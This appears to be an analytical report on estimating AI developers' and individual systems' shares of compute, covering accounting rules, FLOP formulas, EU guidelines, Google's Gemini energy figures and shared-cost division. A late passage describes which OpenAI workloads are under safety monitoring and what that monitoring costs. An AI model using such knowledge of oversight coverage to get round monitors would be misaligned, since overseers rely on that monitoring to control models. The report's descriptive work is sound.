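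Computing for models hosted by cloud companies remains hard to assign to a developer. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all serve Claude. Epoch AI follows each developer's accounts. Anthropic records all the revenue from these sales and pays for the computing, so Epoch AI includes that computing in Anthropic's total. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and didn't pay for the chips, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total.

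The amounts are large enough to affect comparisons. Microsoft's chips might increase OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, and Epoch AI's earlier article gave 50% as an upper bound. Epoch AI infers that the hosted portion is about 10% for Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million as their share of revenue in 2025, which suggests sales of roughly $1 billion through them, or 20 to 25% of Anthropic's revenue. The hosted share of compute is lower than this because most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training instead of inference.

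Epoch AI's published estimate for OpenAI is about 1.5 times its estimate for Anthropic. Adding a full 25% to OpenAI's total for Microsoft's chips raises the ratio to 1.8. Removing hosted models from Anthropic's total instead raises it to 1.6. Either change would treat the two companies consistently, so Epoch AI's accounting rule makes them look closer than a consistent rule would.

Copies hosted by other companies should count toward one AI system's compute, since the same model does the same work whoever runs the chips. They should not count toward the compute OpenAI could move to a new training run, because OpenAI doesn't control those chips. Counting copies only where OpenAI receives a share of the hosting revenue would give odd results. It would exclude the models Microsoft hosts, because OpenAI has received no share of that revenue since a renegotiation in April 2026, even though the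 models still run on Microsoft's chips.

Epoch AI's totals also include idle chips. Friar acknowledges that "at times, capacity leads usage", though at other times the reverse happens. Contracts can leave a developer paying for chips it doesn't need. CNA reports that about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic planned to spend with six partners was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

Anthropic probably didn't leave a large part of its computing capacity idle in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's filing describes demand that consistently exceeded the available compute. Some chips may still have been idle at times, but the shortage gave Anthropic a strong reason to find work for them. If demand fell, the company's capacity could stay the same for years while it used less of it.

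### New evidence from 2026

Anthropic's filing is the most detailed new source, though it gives costs rather than gigawatts or a split between chip types. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as in the same period of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Spending at that rate would rent about 2.7 million H100e at $1.70 an hour each.

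That is probably too many, because prices have changed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, drawing on the amended filing of 2 November, says that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Scarce capacity may now cost about $4.50 per H100e-hour, based on Google's agreement to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100e. If Anthropic paid that rate for its short-term capacity and used all of it in the third quarter, its total spending would have covered only about 1.9 million H100e.

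Power figures are a better guide for 2026, though they are still second-hand. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Anthropic is expected to have more than 3.5 GW this year, in line with the 3 to 4 GW that OpenAI predicted in its memo. 3.5 GW would run 3.0 million H100e at the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet, or 4.2 million at the efficiency of an all-GB200 fleet.

The spending evidence is compatible with this. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would rise by about two-thirds between mid-August and the end of December. If prices hold steady, the third-quarter range of 1.9 to 2.7 million would grow to 3.1 to 4.5 million. The range from the power figures would be about 7 to 13% of the compute likely to be running worldwide at the end of 2026.

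Larger numbers in the news usually describe future capacity. The amended filing lists about $895 billion of commitments, of which only about $70 billion is due within 12 months. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had reached 10 GW in the United States, but this includes 3 GW contracted in the previous 90 days, and contracted capacity isn't necessarily in operation. OpenAI's spending is a better indication of its growth. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects this spending to more than triple OpenAI's capacity, because newer chips do more computation per dollar.

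The computing capacity a company owns can quickly stop being a guide to how much its own AI lab uses, as SpaceX's case shows. SpaceX now earns its AI revenue mainly by renting capacity to other developers, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* puts the company's computing capacity at 1.7 GW on 30 September 2026, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* says the company expects around 3 GW by the end of the year.

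In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI estimated that by mid-year SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e, with roughly 1.1 million left for SpaceXAI. Google's 280,000 were due to come out of SpaceX's capacity from October. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX could reach about $3.1 billion a month when the full capacity arrives, which Tom's Hardware says is expected in December. Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, so many chips could move from one developer's share to another's within a few months.

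## Measuring the compute of one system from the operator's records

The operator, the company that runs the chips, can measure how much of a developer's capacity one system uses. With full access to the records, it would start by listing every model in the system. A chatbot that looks like one model usually consists of several. One model may route each prompt to one of the others, small classifiers may check prompts and replies for harmful content, and further models may score or rank possible answers. For the internal share, the list must also include copies that work inside the company.

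Next, the operator matches each model to its jobs and each job to its machines. A job is a piece of work that the data centre's software starts, labels and tracks, such as serving one model in one region. The operator then chooses a period and adds up the chip-hours, operations or energy for all these machines.

Chip-hours are the best match for Epoch AI's world totals, because both measure capacity. A job that holds 1,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips for a day takes up 24,000 chip-hours. Each of those chips counts as 2.3 H100e, so the job's average for the day is 2,300 H100e, which the operator can divide by the world's operational compute. Operations and energy are still useful, because an operator can calculate operations even for a training run whose job records no longer exist, and the fullest published measurement of a working AI system is in units of energy.

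### Counting operations from a model's design

To process one token, a language model multiplies each of its parameters by a number and adds the result to a running sum. Epoch AI counts a multiplication and an addition as two FLOP, so a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* FLOP per token.

Training takes about three times as much. After the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, a backward pass works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the backward pass at about twice the cost of the forward pass, because each layer of the model needs two calculations, one for its parameters and one for its inputs. This gives two rules of thumb:

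$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

$$\text{inference FLOP} \approx 2 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens processed}$$

("Active" parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in some designs is only a small part of the total.)

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is a good example for training, because Meta published its details. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

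$$6 \times 405 \times 10^{9} \times 15.6 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations to chip-hours by dividing by the chip's peak speed, its utilisation and the number of seconds in an hour. With an H100's 16-bit peak and 40% utilisation:

$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{25}}{989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.40 \times 3{,}600} \approx 27\ \text{million H100-hours}$$

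Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would take about 68 days at that rate. The result depends heavily on utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a typical range of 20 to 60%. The same training run would take 53 million chip-hours at 20% utilisation and 18 million at 60%.

For inference, suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens and writes 1,186, the length of OpenAI's sample response with hidden reasoning:

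$$2 \times 100 \times 10^{9} \times 2{,}186 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Inference usually runs at lower utilisation than training, but how much lower is uncertain. Denain and Wu estimate utilisation for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model spends much of its time generating text. Their article gives 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. At 10% utilisation, this answer takes 4.4 seconds of one H100's time, and 100 million such answers a day would occupy about 5,100 H100s around the clock, or twice as many at 5%.

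The example also shows a problem with using operations to measure the internal share. Hidden reasoning makes up 86% of the output tokens but only 47% of the operations, because processing each prompt token also takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Its share of chip time is probably closer to 86%, because a chip can process all the prompt tokens together but has to generate output tokens one at a time, and it spends much of each step waiting for data from memory.

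### Where the formulas fail

Both formulas leave out the compute used by attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention adds a fraction roughly equal to the number of tokens in the context divided by 12 times the model's width (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token). Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% for texts of 8,000 tokens and 67% for texts of 131,000.

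Long texts were only about 5% of that model's training, so the simple formula's overall error should be around 7%. Erben and colleagues' detailed count is 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 7% above the formula's 3.8 × 10²⁵.

The error can be much larger for agents. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports that agentic work has raised the median prompt length from around 1,000 tokens to 68,000. Attention would add about 35% to the compute needed to process a prompt that long with Llama 3.1 405B. An agent also typically sends its whole history back to the model at every step, but the operator's software can reuse stored results for text it has already processed. Counting every token in full would then overestimate the compute.

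Errors can be largest with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues advise counting only these active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters and uses 50 billion for each token, entering the full trillion in the formula overstates the compute 20-fold.

Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again during the backward pass. If it repeats the entire forward pass, the chips perform about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. Inference software may use a small model to draft several tokens for the large one to check. Counting only output tokens misses the computation the large model performs on drafted tokens it rejects.

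The operator can instead count from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. The time includes all repeated and wasted work, but an operator that uses MFU as the utilisation figure loses this advantage because MFU leaves out repeated work. According to Erben and colleagues, a GPU's utilisation reading also can't be split between two programs running on it at once, so an operator that wants separate totals may have to give each program its own chips.

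In a comparison shown by Erben and colleagues, the two methods typically differed by a factor of about 1.4 across 23 models for which Epoch AI could make both estimates. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because outsiders usually have to guess at utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators, because it is simpler and reveals less about a model's design. An operator has the information for both methods, and a large gap between the results would be a good reason to look for a missing job or a wrong parameter count.

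### The European Commission's rules for training compute

An annex to the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets out the EU's rules for such a count. The rules matter because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models have extra duties, including evaluating safety and reporting serious incidents. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the threshold amount of compute to train.

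Developers may calculate training compute from the hardware or from the model's architecture. If the number of chips changes during training, a developer using the hardware method calculates each period separately and adds the results. For large language models, the architecture method uses the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit operation.

The guidelines restrict this formula to some "large" dense models (dense models use all their parameters for every token). A footnote, seemingly by mistake, calls a model large if its number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. Any model with a billion parameters easily passes that test. The 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which the guidelines cite, uses the model's width instead of its number of parameters, and models with long contexts can fail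 that test.

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The list of exceptions is long:

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming (tests in which people try to make the model misbehave) |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
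| Training earlier models whose parameters went into this one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs help to teach this one |
| Any other work that directly updates the parameters | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Recalculating intermediate results to save memory |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, for instance, it has to count all 100. This is stricter than the advice of Erben and colleagues, who would have left out the generation of reusable synthetic data, partly because a developer that buys such data wouldn't have to count it.

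The developer's estimate must be, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Still, 30% is a demanding standard for the hardware method, as one of the Commission's own examples shows. An image model took 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation:

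$$200{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 300 \times 10^{12} \times 0.50 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

At the 21% utilisation that the Beam team reported for its own training, the estimate would be 4.5 × 10²², less than half as much. A developer that wants to keep its error within 30% has to measure its utilisation instead of assuming a typical value.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the July amendment to the AI Act postponed many other duties but not those for general-purpose models.

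A count that follows the guidelines understates the total share because it leaves out all the compute the model uses after release and most of the compute used for the research behind it. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Much of the rest supported several models at once.

### Google's measurement of Gemini prompts

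The fullest published measurement of an AI product in use is from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the energy used by one text prompt to the Gemini assistant in May 2025, based on the company's internal telemetry.

They followed much the same steps as the ideal operator. They identified all the language models that serve the Gemini app, including those that score, rank, classify and route prompts. They matched the models to job labels and the jobs to machines, then measured power at the machines' power supplies. For each machine they also recorded how long it was assigned to a job and how much of that time it sat idle. The total energy for a model is a sum over machines and hours:

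$$E_{\text{total}} = \sum P_{\text{total}} \times t_{\text{total}} \times \text{PUE}$$

*P* is a machine's average power and *t* the time it was assigned to the model. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the energy of the whole data centre divided by the energy of its computing equipment. Google's average is 1.09, so cooling and other overhead add 9%. Overhead and idle energy have their own equations:

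$$E_{\text{overhead}} = \sum P_{\text{total}} \times t_{\text{total}} \times (\text{PUE} - 1) \qquad E_{\text{idle}} = \sum P_{\text{idle}} \times t_{\text{idle}}$$

The remaining energy is used by active machines. Google divides it between the AI chips and the host (the ordinary processor and memory that support them) in proportion to their power.

In a hypothetical example, 100 machines serve a model for a day, drawing an average of 5 kilowatts each, in a data center with a PUE of 1.1. Total energy use is 13,200 kilowatt-hours, including 1,200 of overhead. If each machine is idle for four hours and draws 2 kilowatts while idle, idling uses 800 kilowatt-hours, leaving 11,200 for active work. If the machines answer 55 million prompts that day, the total comes to 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) per prompt.

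That is also Google's result for the median prompt. Google published a second figure of 0.10 Wh, using a narrower **measurement boundary**, the list of what a measurement counts. The paper gives each component for two samples of data centres:

| Energy per median prompt (Wh) | Most efficient 10% of data centres | Whole fleet |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI chips at work | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.04 | 0.06 |
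| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| All components | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The narrow figure counts only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data centres. Adding the other equipment raises it from 0.10 to 0.17, and including Google's less efficient data centres raises it to 0.24. *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), the company's summary for the public, attributes the gap between 0.10 and 0.24 to the equipment left out and doesn't mention the different sample.

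What to count for one system depends on the world total it is compared with. Epoch AI's world total for operational compute includes idle chips, so the system's total should include the idle chips that the operator keeps in reserve for it. Cooling should be left out when calculating a share of computing capacity, but included when calculating a share of the 29.6 gigawatts that the AI Index gives for the world's AI data centres. Energy use is a poor measure of idle capacity because idle machines draw less power. In the invented example, the machines are idle 17% of the time, but that idle time accounts for only 6% of the energy used.

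Google's boundary excludes training, data storage, users' own devices and the networks outside its data centres. The paper leaves training for future work, so its method covers only part of the total share. It reports energy per prompt but not the number of prompts or the total energy. Either figure would have been far more useful to outsiders estimating Gemini's share. Vahdat and Dean note that no independent party has verified the data.

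The date of the measurement also matters, because Elsworth and colleagues found that the median prompt's energy had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies almost 8 Wh in May 2024. They attribute most of the fall to better models. Part of it could come from how Google defines the median. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average, and takes the average of the model that serves the middle prompt. If Google moves many users to a smaller model, the median can drop suddenly even if no model has become more efficient.

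Google doesn't seem to have published a newer figure. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* still relied on the 2025 paper. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT prompt in June 2025. He didn't say what that figure included, so we can't tell whether it would be higher or lower than Google's if both were measured the same way.

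Most newer figures are outside estimates. VTC News' *Chatbot AI nào phát thải lớn nhất?*, a November 2026 report on work by the Sustainable AI Group, gives 2.8 Wh for an ordinary conversation with Claude Fable 5 and 76.2 Wh for a multi-step task lasting one to two hours. These figures are not directly comparable with Google's, because the researchers had no access to Anthropic's records and a conversation is a different unit from a prompt.

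### From one prompt to the whole system

Multiplying Google's 0.24 Wh for the median prompt by the number of prompts would underestimate Gemini's total energy use, because a few long tasks use far more energy than the median prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because extreme cases have little effect on it, which makes it a good description of a typical prompt. To calculate a total, the operator needs to include those extreme cases.

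The estimates for Claude Fable 5 show how large the error could be. Suppose the system handles only ordinary conversations at 2.8 Wh and long tasks at 76.2 Wh:

| Long tasks as a share of all sessions | True average (Wh) | Average divided by median | Long tasks' share of energy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 3.5 | 1.3 | 22% |
| 5% | 6.5 | 2.3 | 59% |
| 20% | 17.5 | 6.2 | 87% |

The median is 2.8 Wh in every row. At 5% long tasks, a million sessions would use about 6.5 MWh, but multiplying the median by a million gives 2.8 MWh. Rarer tasks can matter as much if they are large enough. VTC News cites an estimate by Vals AI, a firm that tests AI models, that building a software application can have 10,000 times the environmental impact of a simple query. If one request in 10,000 were to build such an application, the total would double without changing the median.

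A rough calculation shows that the median may capture little of Gemini's energy use. TechRadar reports that the app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026. If each of them sent five text prompts a day at the median of 0.24 Wh, the average power would be only 50 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's chip fleet suggests that the chips drew roughly 1.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Long prompts don't explain all of the difference, since training, research, video and business customers must account for much of it. But 50 megawatts would still be a large underestimate of Gemini's total.

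Using the average energy per token instead of the median per prompt solves only part of the problem. In tests on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent working through tasks one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a server with a full load of requests. The chips had fewer requests to process together, the agent's context kept growing, and the chips sat idle while its tools ran. A commercial operator would probably see a smaller gap, because it can use idle chips to process other users' requests.

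Token counts are a much better measure of compute within one kind of task. The same tests found that extended thinking produced 21 to 75% more tokens per problem, while the energy per token changed by less than 1%. An operator could therefore use token counts to estimate how compute is divided between hidden reasoning and visible answers for similar questions, but not to compare a chat with several hours of programming by an agent.

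Agents also make it harder to know which work belongs to a request. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, points out that one request can trigger several model calls as well as searches and other tools, so measuring only the main call may understate the energy used. The operator can avoid this by labeling every call with the request that started it and adding up the chip-hours under each label, including time the chips spent waiting. This method doesn't require a typical prompt.

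## Dividing shared compute among systems and purposes

If jobs are labelled, an operator can add up the chip-hours it spends on work for a single system. But much of a developer's compute serves several systems at once. An experiment with a new training method may improve every later model. One model may generate synthetic training data for others, and several products may start from the same base model, a general model that the developer then trains further for each use. The developer may also keep idle chips in reserve in case demand for any product surges. The total chip-hours for this shared compute are in the operator's records, but one system's share depends on the rule chosen for dividing them.

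Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tried to work out what GPT-5 had cost OpenAI to develop. They estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development (R&D) in 2025, including staff, but found "no conceptually clean way" to assign part of it to GPT-5. It was unclear whether to include failed experiments or work on the earlier reasoning models o1 and o3. As an illustration, they counted everything OpenAI spent on R&D in the four months between the releases of o3 and GPT-5, about $5 billion. Starting in January would have made the period seven months. Both periods also include the cost of research that probably helped GPT-5's successors.

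### Three rules applied to one company

Suppose a company has an average of 100,000 H100e running over a year and sells two products, a chatbot and a coding agent:

| Use (H100e) | Chatbot | Coding agent | Shared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serving users | 30,000 | 10,000 | |
| Final training of each product | 4,000 | 6,000 | |
| Training the base model for both | | | 10,000 |
| Experiments and synthetic data | | | 30,000 |
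| Idle reserve | | | 10,000 |
| Total | 34,000 | 16,000 | 50,000 |

The simplest rule is to count only direct use, which gives the coding agent 16,000 H100e, or 16% of the company's compute.

Another rule divides the shared compute in proportion to direct use. The coding agent has 32% of the direct use, so it gets 32% of the shared 50,000. That adds another 16,000 and doubles its share of the total from 16% to 32%.

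A third rule counts what the company would have saved without the coding agent, with the chatbot unchanged. It would have saved the 16,000 of direct use but nothing on the base model, which the chatbot needs anyway. Suppose its researchers judge that they would have skipped experiments worth 6,000 H100e, and that the reserve could have been 2,000 smaller. The coding agent's total is then 24%. If the same exercise for the chatbot finds savings of 9,000 on experiments and 7,000 on the reserve, the results are:

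| Rule | Coding agent | Chatbot | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct use only | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Shared costs in proportion | 32% | 68% | 0% |
| What would be saved | 24% | 50% | 26% |

If the company had 5% of the world's running compute, the coding agent's total share would be 0.8%, 1.6% or 1.2%, even though all three figures come from the same accurate records.

Direct use is the easiest to measure, but it leaves half of this company's compute unassigned. Proportional division assigns everything, so the systems' shares add up to the developer's share. But a system's figure can change even when its own work doesn't. If the chatbot's users doubled and the shared work stayed the same, the coding agent's total would fall from 32,000 to 26,000 H100e. The result also depends on what the proportions are based on. If they were based only on the compute that serves users, the coding agent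 would get a quarter of the shared compute and end up with 28.5% of the company's total.

The savings rule depends on a guess about what the company would have done otherwise. It also needs a clear definition of "saved", because a developer can quickly find other work for freed chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI agents, includes an example. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on Astra, a then-unreleased model. Over the next week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

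Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs before the restriction, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting Astra therefore freed many chips for other work but barely reduced the number in use. A system's share should include the freed chips, since they were working on Astra until OpenAI moved them. A week is also too short to show whether a developer would eventually rent fewer chips.

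Legal thresholds can require another rule. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute total for each of the invented company's two products would include all of the base model's compute, because both products start from that model's parameters. That makes sense for testing each model against a threshold, but adding the two totals would count the base model's compute twice.

Shared work can cross company boundaries. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic presumably recorded the compute for these exchanges as Claude serving a customer. Under the savings rule, it would count toward MiniMax's models, because without them nobody would have asked for the exchanges.

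Proportional division seems the best default for the total share, because the results for all systems add up to the developer's compute. An estimate should also give the direct figure, so that readers can see how much of the result comes from the division rule.

### Research, final training and serving users

The choice of rule would matter little if developers spent most of their compute on training and serving finished models. Denain and Wu's study from March 2026 suggests they don't. It compares the cost of final training runs, the ones that produce released models, with everything a company spends on compute for R&D:

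| Company and spending period | R&D compute spending | Final training runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Neither company gave the cost of its final training runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the number of operations needed to train each released model. They converted the operations to chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They matched each spending period with models released about one quarter later, because a company pays for development before the release. When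 a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

The uncertainty estimate comes from repeating the calculation 50,000 times with different values for price, utilisation and any unknown training compute. Each repetition used the same price and set of utilisation rates for every model, on the assumption that these depend mostly on market conditions. An error in the price therefore doesn't average out across models.

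MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the company's percentage falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound for MiniMax's other models, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's figure may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers outside computing services but not the hardware it owns.

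The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. The documents, which included forecasts for the last quarter of the year, listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. Assuming three would raise the R&D total to $6 billion and lower the final runs' share to 8%.

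The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, the largest run, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and the high ends $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, so it seems safe to conclude that final runs made up a minority of that spending.

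A project's share of compute spending can differ from its share of operations performed. Denain and Wu point out that experiments usually have lower utilisation than final runs, because chips wait between jobs and some jobs fail. If OpenAI's final runs had 30% utilisation and its other R&D had 15%, the final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but 17.5% of the operations. The spending figure is closer to a share of capacity, because a developer pays for rented chips whether or not they are busy.

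Total compute spending also includes inference, which serves users. According to OpenAI's 2024 documents, inference cost $1.8 billion, bringing the total to $6.8 billion. Final training runs made up about 7% of that total, inference 26%, and other R&D 67%. Some of that 67% served a single system, but it is the hardest part to divide among systems using job labels.

The split between R&D and serving users differs between companies and changes quickly:

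| Company and period | R&D and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% |

The even split for OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 announcement. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on inference that year, which is 54% of its reported $16.3 billion in cloud spending. An even split is therefore more likely than the 40% share of compute they assumed went to inference when they divided up OpenAI's staff costs.

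Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for training, based on press reports, and $2.7 billion for inference, inferred from the company's revenue and profit margin. For 2026, Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's stock market filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending, and free access to Claude for up to another 7%. Customers wanted more compute than Anthropic had, so the low percentage doesn't mean demand was weak.

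Anthropic's split also depends on an undisclosed rule for dividing compute between training, research and serving. The filing describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Staff use of Claude is in the same category as training and research, so the 66% is not an estimate of the internal share.

### What counts as internal use

Besides hidden reasoning, the internal share includes work for the developer's own staff, evaluations and monitoring.

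Hidden reasoning's share of output tokens varies widely. It was 86% in OpenAI's sample response. In the tests on Blackwell chips, extended thinking added 21 to 75% to the tokens per problem, so hidden reasoning made up 17 to 43% of the output if the visible answers stayed the same length. If chip time divides in the same proportions as tokens, a developer that uses half its compute to serve users might use 9 to 43% of its total compute on hidden reasoning. The average across all of a product's requests would narrow this range more than another sample response would.

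By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents' total running time was lower than its staff's total working time. A workday here is eight hours, so 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours, roughly equivalent to one agent running day and night for each researcher.

This figure measures running time, not compute. An agent that waits an hour for a test to finish adds an hour of running time but may need very little chip time. OpenAI's spending data is closer to a measure of compute. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. ("Researcher" means any member of the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.)

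If daily use follows a lognormal distribution, in which a few people use far more than the rest, these two figures imply an average of about $3,800 per researcher per day. For an assumed 2,000 researchers working 250 days a year, that would be $1.9 billion, or just under 4% of the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. The actual compute cost would be lower, because customer prices include a profit margin. But OpenAI's data leaves out some agent use, and other departments use agents too. This rough estimate is not far below the 6% that Dean forecast for a leading company at the end of 2027.

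Experiments that an agent starts should be counted separately from the agent's own inference. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare two training methods, and it runs the comparison on 500 chips. The agent's inference is internal use, but the 500 chips are training other models and would have done the same work if the researcher had started the job. Counting those chips as experiments keeps the figure for agents from growing just because agents start jobs that people used to start. An operator could still record which experiments agents started, to show how much of the company's compute agents direct.

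**Evaluations.** Developers test models for ability and safety, both during training and before release. Tests of a finished model are easy to assign to that model, but tests during research are harder to separate from other research computing because most experiments end with one. The evaluation figure could therefore change a good deal depending on whether an operator labels these tests as evaluations or as part of the experiments.

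Developers also use compute to monitor what their models are doing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies substantially between workloads. At that rate, if the monitored inference takes 15% of a developer's compute, monitoring takes another 3%.

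The 20% figure applies to only part of what OpenAI runs. The company requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for all models at least as capable as its Sol model, and for any use of Astra with tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said that the figure reflects internal research. "Inference" is also broader here than in the company's accounts, because it includes the large amount of text a model generates during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's monitoring covers that text, although the compute used to generate it would normally count as training.

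The same chip-hours can easily fall into two of these categories. An agent working for staff also produces hidden reasoning, and monitoring also covers evaluations that use tools. An operator can avoid double counting by first sorting jobs by purpose, then splitting only the customer-facing ones into hidden reasoning and visible answers. Monitoring should have its own line and count towards the system being monitored, even if a different model does the checking, because the company would not need the monitoring without that system.

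### A proposal for regular reporting

Developers could publish or confidentially report these divisions on a regular schedule. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose this as one of 14 ways to track how far AI is taking over AI research. Most of them worked at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Their metric is the amount of compute, in FLOP, that a company uses for each of these activities:

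- pre-training, mid-training and post-training (successive stages of training a model)
- evaluation
- experimentation
- internal inference, such as coding and research agents
- external deployment

They are most interested in the ratio of internal inference to external deployment, because a company that is simply growing would probably use more of both. They rate the feasibility as moderate to high, since companies already track compute closely to control costs and plan purchases. The main work would be sorting that compute into categories. They suggest one automatic classifier could label the jobs on a company's chips and another could label its internal chat and agent logs.

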